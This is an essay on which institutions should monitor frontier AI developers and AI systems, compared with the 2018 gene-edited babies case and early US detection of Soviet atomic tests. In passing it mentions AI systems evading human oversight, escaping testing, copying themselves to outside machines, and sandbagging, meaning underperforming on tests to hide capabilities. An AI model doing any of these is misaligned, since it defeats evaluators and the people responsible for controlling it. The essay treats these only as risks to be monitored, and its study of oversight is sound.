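# Who Monitors Powerful AI Actors Before Any Institution Has a Mandate

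## What does it take for monitoring to be somebody's job?

Monitoring means watching something continuously to detect a dangerous capability, event or breach in time to respond. For older dangers, a known institution usually does this. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and in Britain the domestic security service, MI5, looks for terrorists and foreign spies. Artificial intelligence has brought a new kind of powerful actor, namely the companies and states that build the most capable systems, and sometimes the systems themselves. Many experts and officials worry about these actors, but far fewer have the duty, powers and staff to do anything about them.

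Britain is a good example of the difference. On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) reprints the speech, most of which concerns terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. Near the end McCallum discussed the use of AI by terrorists and hostile states, and then "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios but that it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm, and he ended the passage with "We're on the case."

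It is hard to say who "we" were, or what the case was. Just before, McCallum had mentioned three organisations: MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. He said the public would expect them to be "thinking deeply", but he put none of them in the lead. He announced no unit, budget or legal power for the purpose, though in the same speech he presented a new centre for young people drifting towards extremism and credited the National Security Act of 2023 with closing old weaknesses in the law on state threats.

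The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) made a firmer claim than the speech did, reporting that British spies had "begun work on tackling" rogue AI. They may have, since a secret service need not announce its projects. But the speech did not identify who would be at fault if an AI system escaped its developer's control and no one noticed.

The remark still had effects. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, built a House of Lords debate around it on 8 January 2026, so a minister had to respond. In the debate record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked for legislation with "clear mandates, not advisory powers". Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping AI controllable. He gave no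 institution a new task. On 13 October 2026, McCallum used his next annual speech to announce an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. The announcement came a year after the "on the case" remark, and the centre has only part of the job.

### The actors

A powerful AI actor here means a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI, or an AI system that itself takes consequential actions. The three are very different to monitor.

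The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. A firm can drop out of this group if it stops improving its models. Lawmakers sometimes identify these firms by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so that they don't have to examine every model. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Training compute is crude because it doesn't measure what a model can do, and better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

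A state programme may do the same technical work, but a foreign regulator cannot fine it or demand its records. Other governments learn about it through treaties, if the state has signed any, or through spying.

The AI systems that might count as actors are mostly agents. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits, an AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little human direction. A person gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and the agent chooses each step after looking at the result of the last. The worry concerns only agents whose actions matter a great deal and whom people can no longer direct, constrain or stop, which specialists call loss of control.

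In a briefing for the January debate, the House of Lords Library distinguished between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system undermines its overseers, either because someone built it to do so or because its goals differ from what its makers intended. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight because the decisions come too fast or look too reliable to question, or because competitors have automated and they feel they must follow. The passive kind is awkward for a security service because it involves no intruder or plot and may not happen on any particular day.

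Even the active kind fits badly with how such services work. A court can summon a company's directors, and a spy has a handler and a motive, but an AI system has no legal personality or address, and copies of it may run on machines without the owner's knowledge. McCallum allowed for this in 2025 when he said that AI might never "mean" us harm. In the 2026 speech, which LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes in part, he went further and said there is no historical experience of "facing an actor which is smarter than we are".

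### Noticing, judging, telling and stopping

Responding to a danger involves four separate tasks: noticing that something is happening, judging what it means, warning the people at risk while they can still protect themselves, and stopping it. Judgment is needed because many alarms are false and some real ones look unremarkable.

One body rarely does all of this, for good reasons. In British counter-terrorism, MI5 and the police do much of the noticing. The judging falls to the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which has worked inside MI5 since June 2003. According to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*, it assesses all intelligence on international terrorism, sets threat levels and issues warnings, so it does a good share of the telling too. Stopping may take an arrest and then a trial, which MI5 has to leave to others. Around the time of the 2025 speech, a prosecution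 of alleged spies for China had collapsed. McCallum said he was frustrated, in remarks carried by PBS's *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat*, but prosecution decisions were not MI5's to make. They shouldn't be, since few people would want the service that gathers suspicions to decide who stands trial. The split works because each body knows which task it holds and who takes over next.

With AI the handovers are less clear. The AI Security Institute is partly responsible for noticing problems. In a parliamentary exchange in Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, a minister described its tests of frontier models against "red lines" that include deception and autonomous self-replication (a system copying itself without human help). The developers see much more, because they run the models every day. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reported that on the day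 of the 2026 speech OpenAI told MPs that more incidents of rogue AI might come to light, after a year in which agents had already escaped from testing. Parliament was relying on the company to notice such incidents and disclose them.

The new centre's task is to judge AI threats. According to Constantin, it pools expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, and McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government one assessment instead of several competing ones. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, summarising a report by Politico Europe, adds that the government will decide how to respond. The risks it lists for the centre are terrorism, hostile states and biological weapons, all cases of people misusing AI. McCallum did say that risks "posed by AI itself" deserve attention,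 "including in MI5", but he seems not to have said explicitly that judging those risks is the centre's job.

The National Cyber Security Centre is the obvious candidate for telling those affected, since it already advises organisations on cyber attacks. It would probably alert a hospital with an escaped agent in its network, if the agent looked like a cyber attack. Stopping is the weakest of the four. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister answered that existing expert regulators will regulate AI, informed by the institute's findings. That works well enough for a biased hiring tool, but it is much less clear which regulator deals with a system that nobody is deploying for any purpose.

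### The parts of a mandate

A mandate is a recognised assignment of a task to an institution. A working mandate has six parts: a duty to act, legal power, access to information, expertise, money, and someone to report to.

Of these, duty is the easiest to imitate in a speech. An institution with a duty to monitor fails if it does nothing, which isn't true of one that is only interested in the subject. A duty need not come from a statute. MI5's *About us* dates the service's founding to 1909 and the first legislation to include its functions to 1989, so for eighty years everyone concerned knew what MI5 was for without an Act that set it out.

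Legal power is the ability to compel, for example by entering a building, demanding a document, imposing a fine or ordering a shutdown. It is different from access, though people often confuse the two. A regulator may have the power to punish a breach but no means of seeing it, while a tester may be invited to see a great deal but be unable to order anything. Expertise and money need less explanation, but it matters what the money is for. Lord Leong's £15 million pays for research, which does not put anyone on duty overnight.

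Monitors need someone to report to, who can receive their warnings and ask why no warning came. The Joint State Threats Assessment Team, another MI5 body, judges threats from foreign states. MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team* explains that the team answers to a board of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and policy departments, with MI5's director general ultimately responsible.

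Monitoring may achieve little if any one part of it is missing. Suppose the AI Security Institute's testers find that an American model already used in British hospitals has a strong tendency to copy itself to outside machines. The testers have the expertise and the budget. They have access, because the government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, and they have ministers to report to. But they have no legal power to have the model withdrawn, so its withdrawal depends on the goodwill of the company or on the US government. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (August 2026) pointed out that the US government had shown it could have American models taken out of service.

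This is a mandate gap, in which people recognise a danger but no institution has a mandate that covers it. Such a gap can exist even when a regulator in a related area has strong powers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater, and Lord Leong cited this in the debate as a power over chatbots that fall under the Online Safety Act. But an agent that quietly copies itself between data centres is not obviously an online service, so this power may not apply to it.

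Informal concern usually fills the gap. Experts, employees or officials voice worry, but nobody has charged them with acting on it. In the Lords debate, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park recalled that hundreds of AI experts and the head of OpenAI had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Baroness Cass quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, saying that the responsibility "shouldn't be left only to companies". Such concern can be well informed, and some of it here comes from the people building the systems, but signing a statement doesn't oblige anyone to act. Baroness Kidron said in the same debate that AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible, could see clearly or could step in in time. In such systems, nobody has the duty, access or power that a mandate would provide.

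Uncertainty about AI is a decent reason not to write a detailed rulebook now, but a much weaker reason to put off deciding who watches, because a body with that job could work out the definitions as it went. Lord Leong argued for waiting because AI is a general-purpose technology and it is unclear whether to regulate the infrastructure, the data, the model or the use, so a single bill might miss something. Specialists also disagree about what they are looking for. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differed widely. It then drew 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works and proposed three degrees of loss of control: minor deviations, events that are very costly but possible to contain, and human extinction. Different degrees surely call for different powers, and a legislature that fixed those powers too early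 could fix them badly. A report by the research organisation RAND, which the British government commissioned, put agreed criteria for detection among its main recommendations.

### Declared and undeclared actors

Even a monitor with a complete mandate needs to know whom to watch. A declared actor has reported itself and its work to the monitor, either because a law requires it or because it has agreed to. The monitor then checks the report against the facts. An undeclared actor has reported nothing, so the monitor has to search for it. Nuclear inspectors use a related distinction between undeclared activity, which a state has hidden from them, and misuse of material that it has reported.

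A compute threshold in a law sets which firms must report to the authorities, so it identifies only those that count their operations honestly and declare them. Finding the others takes other sources of information. Lord Goldsmith mentioned the supply chain, since the most advanced systems need chips that are made on a few very specialised machines and end up in very large data centres. RAND recommended disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, would make cloud computing firms liable for AI systems that have escaped control and are running on their hardware, which would give those firms a reason to look for them.

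AI is also hard to monitor because a system may hide from the company that declares it. The House of Lords Library describes "sandbagging", the possibility that a system underperforms on tests to conceal what it can do. A developer could then honestly report everything it knows and still be wrong. And if a copy of a registered model starts running on somebody else's machines, the monitor's list still includes the developer but not the copy, which no one has thought to look for.

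## How can a danger be widely known and still be nobody's job?

A copy of an AI model might run unwatched because nobody has thought to look for it. But a danger can also go unwatched when many well-informed people know about it, as happened in biology in 2018.

### The gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. The Associated Press soon reported that twin girls had already been born. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on embryos from couples in which the father had HIV, hoping to disable a gene the virus uses to enter cells. Fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep a father's infection from his child, so the girls gained little, but they risked cuts in the wrong place, which they could pass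 on to their own children. Three years earlier an international summit of scientists had said any such attempt would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions.

Several American scientists had known for months. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was in China when couples gave their consent. Stephen Quake, a Stanford bioengineer and another former supervisor, heard about the idea in 2016 and about the pregnancy in April 2018. Matthew Porteus, who works on gene therapy at Stanford, learned in February 2018 that He meant to go ahead and tried to talk him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, also heard of the pregnancy that April and replied by email that he disapproved and would "rather not be kept in the loop on this".

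As far as the public record shows, none of these scientists alerted a health authority, and their reasons were ordinary. He Jiankui had spoken to them in confidence. Porteus thought his scolding had worked. Quake understood that a hospital ethics committee had approved the project. It was also unclear whom an American scientist should tell about an experiment in Shenzhen, since no international body took such reports.

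Stanford reviewed its researchers' conduct and cleared them in April 2019, finding that they had taken no part in the work and had raised serious concerns with He. Investigators in Guangdong province had reported in January that He evaded supervision and forged the ethics approval that had reassured people. He had also sent other men to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, whom Chinese rules barred from assisted reproduction. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court was using borrowed authority, a legal power created for one purpose and applied to a new problem. China did not make implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime until 2021.

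The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee within weeks of the news. In July 2021 the committee recommended, among other things, a confidential way for people to report concerns about illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe genome editing. A commission of the American science academies and Britain's Royal Society had proposed a similar international mechanism in 2020, which would receive concerns and pass them to the relevant national authorities. The concerns have to reach national authorities because the WHO cannot itself enter a laboratory and stop an experiment.

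### How responsibility gets lost

Stanford may well have been right that its researchers broke no rule, since no rule told them to report. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the classic account of how this happens. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, which he called the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees call the extreme case a "responsibility void", in which several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. He Jiankui was plainly to blame for the experiment itself, but there was a void in responsibility for noticing and reporting it.

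Thompson thought people escape blame too easily in such cases. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others, and then nobody is responsible. The same goes for people who keep quiet because they assume someone better placed has spoken up. Ignorance also does not excuse people who chose it or were negligent, so asking not to be told would not help much.

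But Thompson also concedes that after an oil spill or a terrorist attack, the damage exceeds everyone's combined share of the blame. He proposes naming particular people in advance as overseers, to monitor an organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, however many hands caused the disaster. Thompson notes the irony that this creates more hands.

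Thompson wrote about single organisations, where somebody at the top can appoint the overseer. In the 2018 case, nobody had authority over all of Stanford, Rice, a Shenzhen hospital and a Chinese university. The causes of a mandate gap therefore go beyond the problem of many hands, and five of them were present in this case.

One reason is that definitions are unclear. He Jiankui's gene-editing project was part research, part fertility treatment and part unlicensed medicine, so anyone who wanted to report it first had to decide which rules it broke. The same problem arises when an AI agent copies itself to a stranger's server, and some AI laws make it worse by requiring reports of only a narrow class of incidents.

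Jurisdiction was also split. The laboratory and the patients were in China, while several of the people with doubts were in the United States, so each institution could think another was better placed to act. This happens inside a single government too. In 1947, American officials found that no agency was responsible for detecting a foreign atomic test.

Secrecy contributed to this without any conspiracy. Scientists routinely keep one another's unpublished work confidential because a rival could steal it. Trade secrets and employment contracts have a similar effect in AI companies, and state programmes also have classification.

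Scientists also feared raising a false alarm. He might have dropped the plan, or the approval might have been genuine. A scientist had very little to gain from accusing him correctly, but would have lost a colleague and some reputation if the accusation was wrong.

There was also nowhere to send a report. The WHO committee's proposal addresses this last cause directly, and it would also ease the fear of a false alarm, because whoever received the report could check the paperwork quietly. The hospital named on He's ethics approval later said that its committee had never met to discuss the project, so one enquiry might have exposed the forgery. The other causes would remain. For example, a person who believes the approval is genuine has no reason to use a hotline.

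### Who should watch a frontier developer?

Closing the gap means choosing a monitor, and the Oxford political philosopher David Miller has a theory of how to choose who should help people who are suffering when it isn't obvious whose responsibility it is. *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) argues that we should look for connections between the possible helpers and the people in need. It names four: having caused the situation, being morally at fault for it, being able to put it right, and sharing a community with the victims. Miller's 2007 book, which Dzah summarises in a master's thesis, adds benefiting from the situation and "outcome responsibility", which covers side effects of what an agent does. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) treats each connection as a source of moral reasons for the agent to act, so several agents can have reasons at once.

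In the case of a frontier developer, different grounds for assigning responsibility point to different parties. Causation points to the developer, which creates whatever danger there is. Moral fault is harder to apply before anything has gone wrong, though some may already lie with the developer's home state if its government knew of the danger, could have required inspections and decided against them. Capacity points to whoever is best at finding dangerous abilities in a model, which in Britain is probably the AI Security Institute. Community points to the government of the people at risk. Patients in a British hospital that relies on an American model have a claim on the British government that they don't have on Washington, so the British government ought to monitor the company, however little of it it can see.

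That makes four candidates. In passages Brooks quotes in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Miller writes that "there is no algorithm" for resolving such conflicts and that we have to rely on our intuitions about how much each connection matters. He accepts this because he thinks the duty is justified mainly by the pressing need and the necessity of finding some particular agent to meet it, so leaving people without help is worse than picking the second-best helper.

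Critics find this too loose. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that a state might cause a harm, be to blame for it, and still have no duty to repair it. Brooks also objects that no international mechanism makes anyone do their share. Dzah wants a clearer procedure that first finds the agents with enough capacity, because it is absurd to assign a task to someone who can't do it, and then weighs the other connections among those who remain.

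Dzah's filter is sensible for famine relief but less decisive for monitoring, because different actors hold the relevant capacities. The developer has access, the evaluator has skill and some independence, and only the home state has the power to compel. Thompson's two requirements for an overseer, independence and knowledge, conflict here, as he said they would. The developer knows the most but is the least independent, and an outside evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill for access gives up some independence to learn more.

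I don't expect intuition to settle on one of the four, and it may not need to, because Miller's grounds fit the separate tasks of monitoring fairly well. The developer can notice and disclose, the evaluator can judge, the home state can stop, and the governments of the people at risk can insist on being told. But unless one named body answers for the whole arrangement, it has the same problem of many hands.

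Miller's theory also suits monitoring imperfectly because it starts from suffering that already exists. Iris Marion Young, a political theorist at Chicago, looked for a kind of responsibility that doesn't depend on finding a culprit. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005), which appeared at full length in 2006, uses the example of sweatshops. Factory bosses who beat workers are guilty under what she calls the liability model, the usual way of assigning responsibility. But exporters put pressure on the bosses, big brands put pressure on the exporters, and shoppers buy the clothes. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to this process shares responsibility for changing it, even though nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular purchase. This responsibility is forward-looking, carries no blame, and can be met only by acting with others.

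By analogy, the investors, chip makers, cloud companies and business customers of a frontier developer would share a responsibility to make sure somebody monitors it. Having done nothing wrong would hardly excuse them, because Young doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing. She thinks this is a practical advantage, since people who feel accused look for someone else to blame. In her view, victims share the responsibility too, partly because of what they know. She cites research showing that employer-run factory monitoring often failed, or even harmed workers, when workers had no meaningful part in it. An AI company's employees might be the closest parallel to those workers.

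Young's model is better at showing that many people share responsibility than at dividing it among them. She names power to influence the process as one factor that should determine how much responsibility each person bears, but leaves the rest of the question for later work. Someone who shares responsibility for a hundred unjust processes can't work on all of them. So she gives a cloud company a reason to help set up a monitor, but no way to tell whether it has done enough.

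### Does a duty that nobody has been given bind anyone?

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, warns that if we assign the duty to prevent climate change to "human beings collectively", no particular person or group has a defined obligation and each can pass it to someone else. He proposed giving the duty to states first, letting each divide the burden among its citizens, and having an international authority set targets, monitor compliance and identify defaulters. This depends on states reaching an agreement, and until they do, the same problem remains.

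The problem also has a philosophical version, which is that an unorganised crowd can't have a duty because it can't deliberate or act. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, accepts this. In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), she argues that a state or the United Nations can bear duties because it has, among other things, a lasting identity and a way of reaching decisions that bind it. The "international community" has neither and so can't be blamed for anything. She argues that a coalition of the willing, a temporary group of states that gathers for one crisis, can't bear duties either, though Collins (2014), in *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?*, disagrees.

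Erskine's reply to the objection starts from the philosopher Virginia Held, who in 1970 imagined three strangers passing a collapsed building. A man inside is bleeding, and it takes all three to lift the beams. Each proposes a different plan, they argue, and the man dies. Held thought the three might not be responsible for failing to lift the beams, because they were not a group that could make decisions, but that each was responsible for failing to help form one. Erskine finds this odd for passers-by, who had no time to organise and should have gone along with any of the plans. The argument suits states better, because their crises are complicated enough to need deliberation and they can often see them coming.

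When a grave danger calls for action, no existing institution can or will act, and no state can manage alone, each capable state or organisation has a duty to help form an informal coalition and then to take part in it. Even though nobody in particular may be obliged to monitor the danger, those who could organise the monitoring are obliged to start organising it. In 2018, the scientists who knew would have had to take only small steps, such as talking to one another and agreeing who would write to the Chinese health ministry.

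I find this a convincing answer to the philosophical objection but only a partly convincing answer to the practical one. Someone still has to move first, and it is nearly as hard to blame a government for not starting a coalition as for not monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* adds that a group may have more important harms to prevent, and that it has to be fair to expect this particular effort from it. With AI, people disagree about that. Erskine's duty applies to crises widely accepted as demanding a response, and a government that doubts whether AI systems could escape control will say that no such crisis exists, but it has a weaker case for refusing to help find out whether they could.

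Erskine doesn't want coalitions to become permanent substitutes for institutions. They can be quicker than the United Nations, but they are poor at processing information and learning from past mistakes, both of which a monitor needs to do well. States can also use them as cover for bypassing international law, a familiar worry since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The states and organisations that form a coalition therefore also have a continuing duty to create or reform a formal body that can take over.

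## Who was first told to watch for foreign atomic bombs?

Erskine's duty to start organising falls on anyone who could do it. In the spring of 1947, one such person was Lewis Strauss, a wealthy banker who had spent the war as an aide to the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal. Strauss had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the American atomic programme from the Army. Only the United States had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves had run the wartime bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had led its Los Alamos laboratory. According to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996), both thought the Soviet Union was still a decade from building a bomb. Strauss wanted to know who would detect a Soviet bomb if they were wrong.

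Fallout from American explosions had turned up thousands of miles away, so in April he wrote that monitoring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover another country's test. His assistant, William Golden, went to find out who was doing this. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that he found no monitoring system. Many government organisations had an interest in the subject, but none had primary responsibility for it.

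Strauss usually gets the credit for starting American monitoring, but the idea was older than his question, and his main contribution was to keep asking. Northrup and Rock's insiders' history, written for the CIA's classified journal, begins in September 1946. That month General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, proposed to Groves that the group coordinate a continuous watch on the atmosphere. Groves didn't answer in writing until the end of December, when he said that the plan was practicable but that the instruments needed development and some military agency ought to do the work. On 14 March 1947, six months after his proposal, Vandenberg wrote to the armed services and the Commission, asking them to join a committee on the matter. Hewlett and Duncan say that the Commission had requested this committee, while Northrup and Rock leave open whether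 Strauss was behind the letter.

### The committee's choice

The committee reported on 30 June 1947. According to the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), a detection system should find the time and place of every large explosion on earth and establish beyond doubt whether any of them was atomic. Listening stations and seismographs would locate and time the explosions. To determine whether they were atomic, planes and ships would collect samples of air and water for laboratories to analyse. The committee thought the whole network would take about two years to build.

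It wanted the air sampling to start at once, before the network was complete. Air always contains some radioactivity, and nobody could recognise an abnormal amount without knowing the normal one. Every new bomb test, American or foreign, would make the normal level harder to measure.

The committee insisted that overall responsibility "must rest in a single authority or organization". It considered a civilian one, such as the National Academy of Sciences, but chose the military after weighing security and the handling of the data. It then recommended the Army Air Forces, provided that the Commission and other agencies helped analyse and evaluate the results. There was a dissenting opinion that a civilian agency would be more suitable. The majority was probably right, given how soon the work had to start, since the Air Forces already had long-range aircraft and crews. But military control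 also made the monitoring secret from the beginning, which caused problems later.

The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, did not consider two years "acceptable or realistic". Strauss went to Forrestal, who could not believe that no one was keeping watch. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006) retells the conversation from Strauss's memoirs. Strauss said that if neither armed service took the job, the Commission would, and it would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes, which would reveal that nobody had been monitoring. Strauss remembered that Forrestal "saw the point immediately". The story flatters Strauss, but the threat was clever because it made the gap embarrassing to the people who could close it.

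### An order without money

That September, General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces overall responsibility for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. They were to collect and evaluate the scientific data and report the resulting intelligence, using existing people and facilities inside and outside the War Department.

Sources disagree about the day. Strauss told the Commission in November that the assignment dated from 5 September. Murphy (2007), writing for the unit that inherited the task, says in *AFTAC celebrates 60th anniversary* that the programme began two days before the Air Force became a separate service, which makes it 16 September. The later date looks more likely because, in the account drawn from Strauss's memoirs, Eisenhower acted after Strauss and Forrestal met in mid-September. The earlier date might refer to a preliminary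 decision, or Strauss may have been wrong.

The order fell well short of a full mandate. According to Northrup and Rock, it provided no funds and gave the programme no priority, and some people later read it as an instruction to manage without extra money. The Atomic Energy Commission was also told late. Its minutes for 26 November (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947) record Strauss's complaint that the Air Force had notified the Commission only on 12 November, two months after taking on the job.

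Strauss also complained that responsibility did not rest on any one person who would stay in post, since military officers rotate. A large advisory committee "only tended to distribute widely the blame for inaction", which is the problem of many hands. He found no sense of urgency, and he drew a parallel with the radar at Pearl Harbor. In December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii had detected the Japanese planes and reported them, but the officer who took the call assumed they were American. Strauss worried that the United States would again have instruments but nobody whose job was to take the readings seriously.

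He also asked whether the words "atomic explosions" in the programme's charter were too narrow. The question was far-sighted, because a country makes plutonium long before it tests a bomb. The general who answered said only that the suggestion would need exploring. By 1951 the detection unit was also tracking Soviet plutonium production by measuring krypton-85, a gas that escapes when chemists process reactor fuel.

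### Catching fallout on paper

When an atomic bomb explodes, uranium or plutonium atoms split into lighter radioactive ones, called fission products. The heat vaporises everything nearby. As the cloud cools, the vapour condenses into tiny particles, which the wind carries away. Winds over the north Pacific blow mostly from the west, so debris from a Soviet test would drift across routes that American weather planes were already flying. A plane carried a sheet of filter paper, 9 by 22 inches, in a holder exposed to the outside air. After landing, technicians put the paper under a Geiger counter, and if the count was too high, they sent it to a laboratory.

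The laboratory ruled out other causes by working out how old the radioactive atoms were. Each kind decays at its own fixed rate. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms in under three days, whereas zirconium-95 takes about 64 days. Eleven days after an explosion, roughly a sixteenth of the molybdenum is left but nearly nine-tenths of the zirconium. Chemists know the proportion in which fission creates the two, so they can calculate when the atoms formed from the proportion they find. If several fission products formed on the same date, one explosion must have made them, because a reactor produces them continuously for months and would leave a mixture of ages.

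Oppenheimer doubted that any of this would work at long range. He expected a bomb exploded high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to collect. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that suitable techniques existed. Tracerlab, a small Boston firm that sold radiation instruments, had heard about the secret project only because one of its engineers was repairing equipment at an Army laboratory. After a meeting in March 1948, its chief scientist, Frederick Henriques, sat up most of the night calculating and concluded that the vapour from such a bomb would clump into particles large enough to collect.

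In the spring of 1948, the United States tested new bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The Air Force used the tests, called Sandstone, to compare methods of detecting distant nuclear explosions. The seismic and acoustic results were disappointing, but air filters collected debris fit for analysis thousands of miles away. The Air Force paid for the trial with leftover Manhattan Project money, which the Commission lent it with Strauss's help, and with advances from other agencies.

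The Sandstone tests were easier to detect than a foreign test would be, because the Air Force knew when and where each bomb would explode. Strauss saw this and asked whether routine detection would need advance notice. The programme's research chief promised that by January 1949 at the latest, a routine watch would operate without it.

### The interim network

In August 1948 the Air Force set up a secret unit to run the programme, the Office of Atomic Energy-1, or AFOAT-1. It asked for $30 million for its first year of research. A Defense Department research committee chaired by Oppenheimer approved only the work on debris and on telling explosions from earthquakes, and the $30 million was cut to $12 million and then $6 million. The committee had reason to be sceptical of acoustic detection after the Sandstone tests, though it made the cuts when hardly anyone in intelligence expected a Soviet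 test soon. CIA estimates in 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr 2009).

AFOAT-1 could afford only the Interim Surveillance Research Net, which was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Northrup and Rock estimate that it used about 1,300 people, including those in supporting roles. The first 111 alerts all had innocent causes, such as volcanoes, earthquakes, and planes that had picked up contamination at Eniwetok.

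Tracerlab gained practice from these false alarms, and the Air Force learned how much radioactivity was normal. At first, a filter from a plane had to show 100 counts a minute to trigger an alert. On 1 August 1949, the unit used its experience to lower the threshold to 50.

### Alert 112

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter showing 85 counts a minute, too low to have set off an alert under the threshold used five weeks earlier. A second filter from the same plane showed 153, so the test would probably have set off an alert under the old threshold too, but by a smaller margin.

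On the Saturday of a holiday weekend, staff at the data centre in Washington had a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing that put the earliest possible Soviet test in 1951. They still trusted the filter readings enough to order more flights. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 flights collected over 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. The crews did not know what they were looking for. Washington also warned London that the air mass was heading for Scotland, and British planes went up to sample it. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the air mass.

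Officials told President Truman early and did not overstate the evidence. The CIA's *Report of Surveillance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an explosion in Asia as one possible cause, alongside volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Meanwhile, Tracerlab used the debris to estimate the time of the test and was off by only an hour. Los Alamos, the British and the Navy, which had been collecting radioactive rainwater, also concluded that the debris came from an atomic explosion. A panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, reviewed the evidence, and Oppenheimer, who was a member, agreed with that conclusion.

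In the middle of this, the Defense Department nearly shut the programme down. A study panel appointed that spring had just recommended cutting the year's budget to a level $1.7 million below what the Air Force had already committed. By 16 September the cut had been made and an order had been issued cancelling further spending. AFOAT-1's defenders persuaded the research board's chairman to reverse it because of what the unit then had in its laboratories.

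Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Advisers had wanted a few more days for analysis, but according to Northrup and Rock, a caller warned that a rumour of the test was about to reach the press.

### What worked, and what nobody had arranged

Putting one organization in charge made the largest difference. When the Central Intelligence Group proposed monitoring in 1946, it got only letters in response, but within eight months of Eisenhower's order, the Air Force had planes collecting debris in the Pacific. The order didn't wait for settled science or a forecast that a Soviet bomb was near, which was fortunate because most experts were wrong about both. But the Air Force had no budget for the work, which would probably have stalled without Strauss, who criticised the effort but also found money for it. That weakens the precedent, because an arrangement that depends on one well-connected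 man is hard to copy. The trial mattered because it settled by experiment an argument that the sceptics had been winning on authority. It also helped that the weather planes were already flying.

AFOAT-1 had no power to respond to a foreign test and did not need any. It could detect a test and, with outside scientists, judge what had happened, but the president decided whether to tell the public. The United States responded by arming. Early in 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and Lehman (2016) argues in *Nuisance to nemesis* that AFOAT-1's data strongly influenced war plans and the rapid growth of the American bomber force. Through monitoring, the government learned that it had lost its nuclear monopoly, but this gave it no way to negotiate over the loss, and there was no agreement for the Soviet Union to have broken.

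The arrangement had no international standing either. The US Air Force was secretly watching the Soviet Union, and everyone else had to take Truman's word for the result because he did not explain how he knew. Moscow still learned of the method from Kim Philby, its agent at the British embassy in Washington. The Air Force did not admit until 1975 that AFOAT-1's successor ran the detection system. The IAEA, whose member states had agreed to admit its inspectors, was not founded until 1957, and an international network for detecting nuclear tests came decades later.

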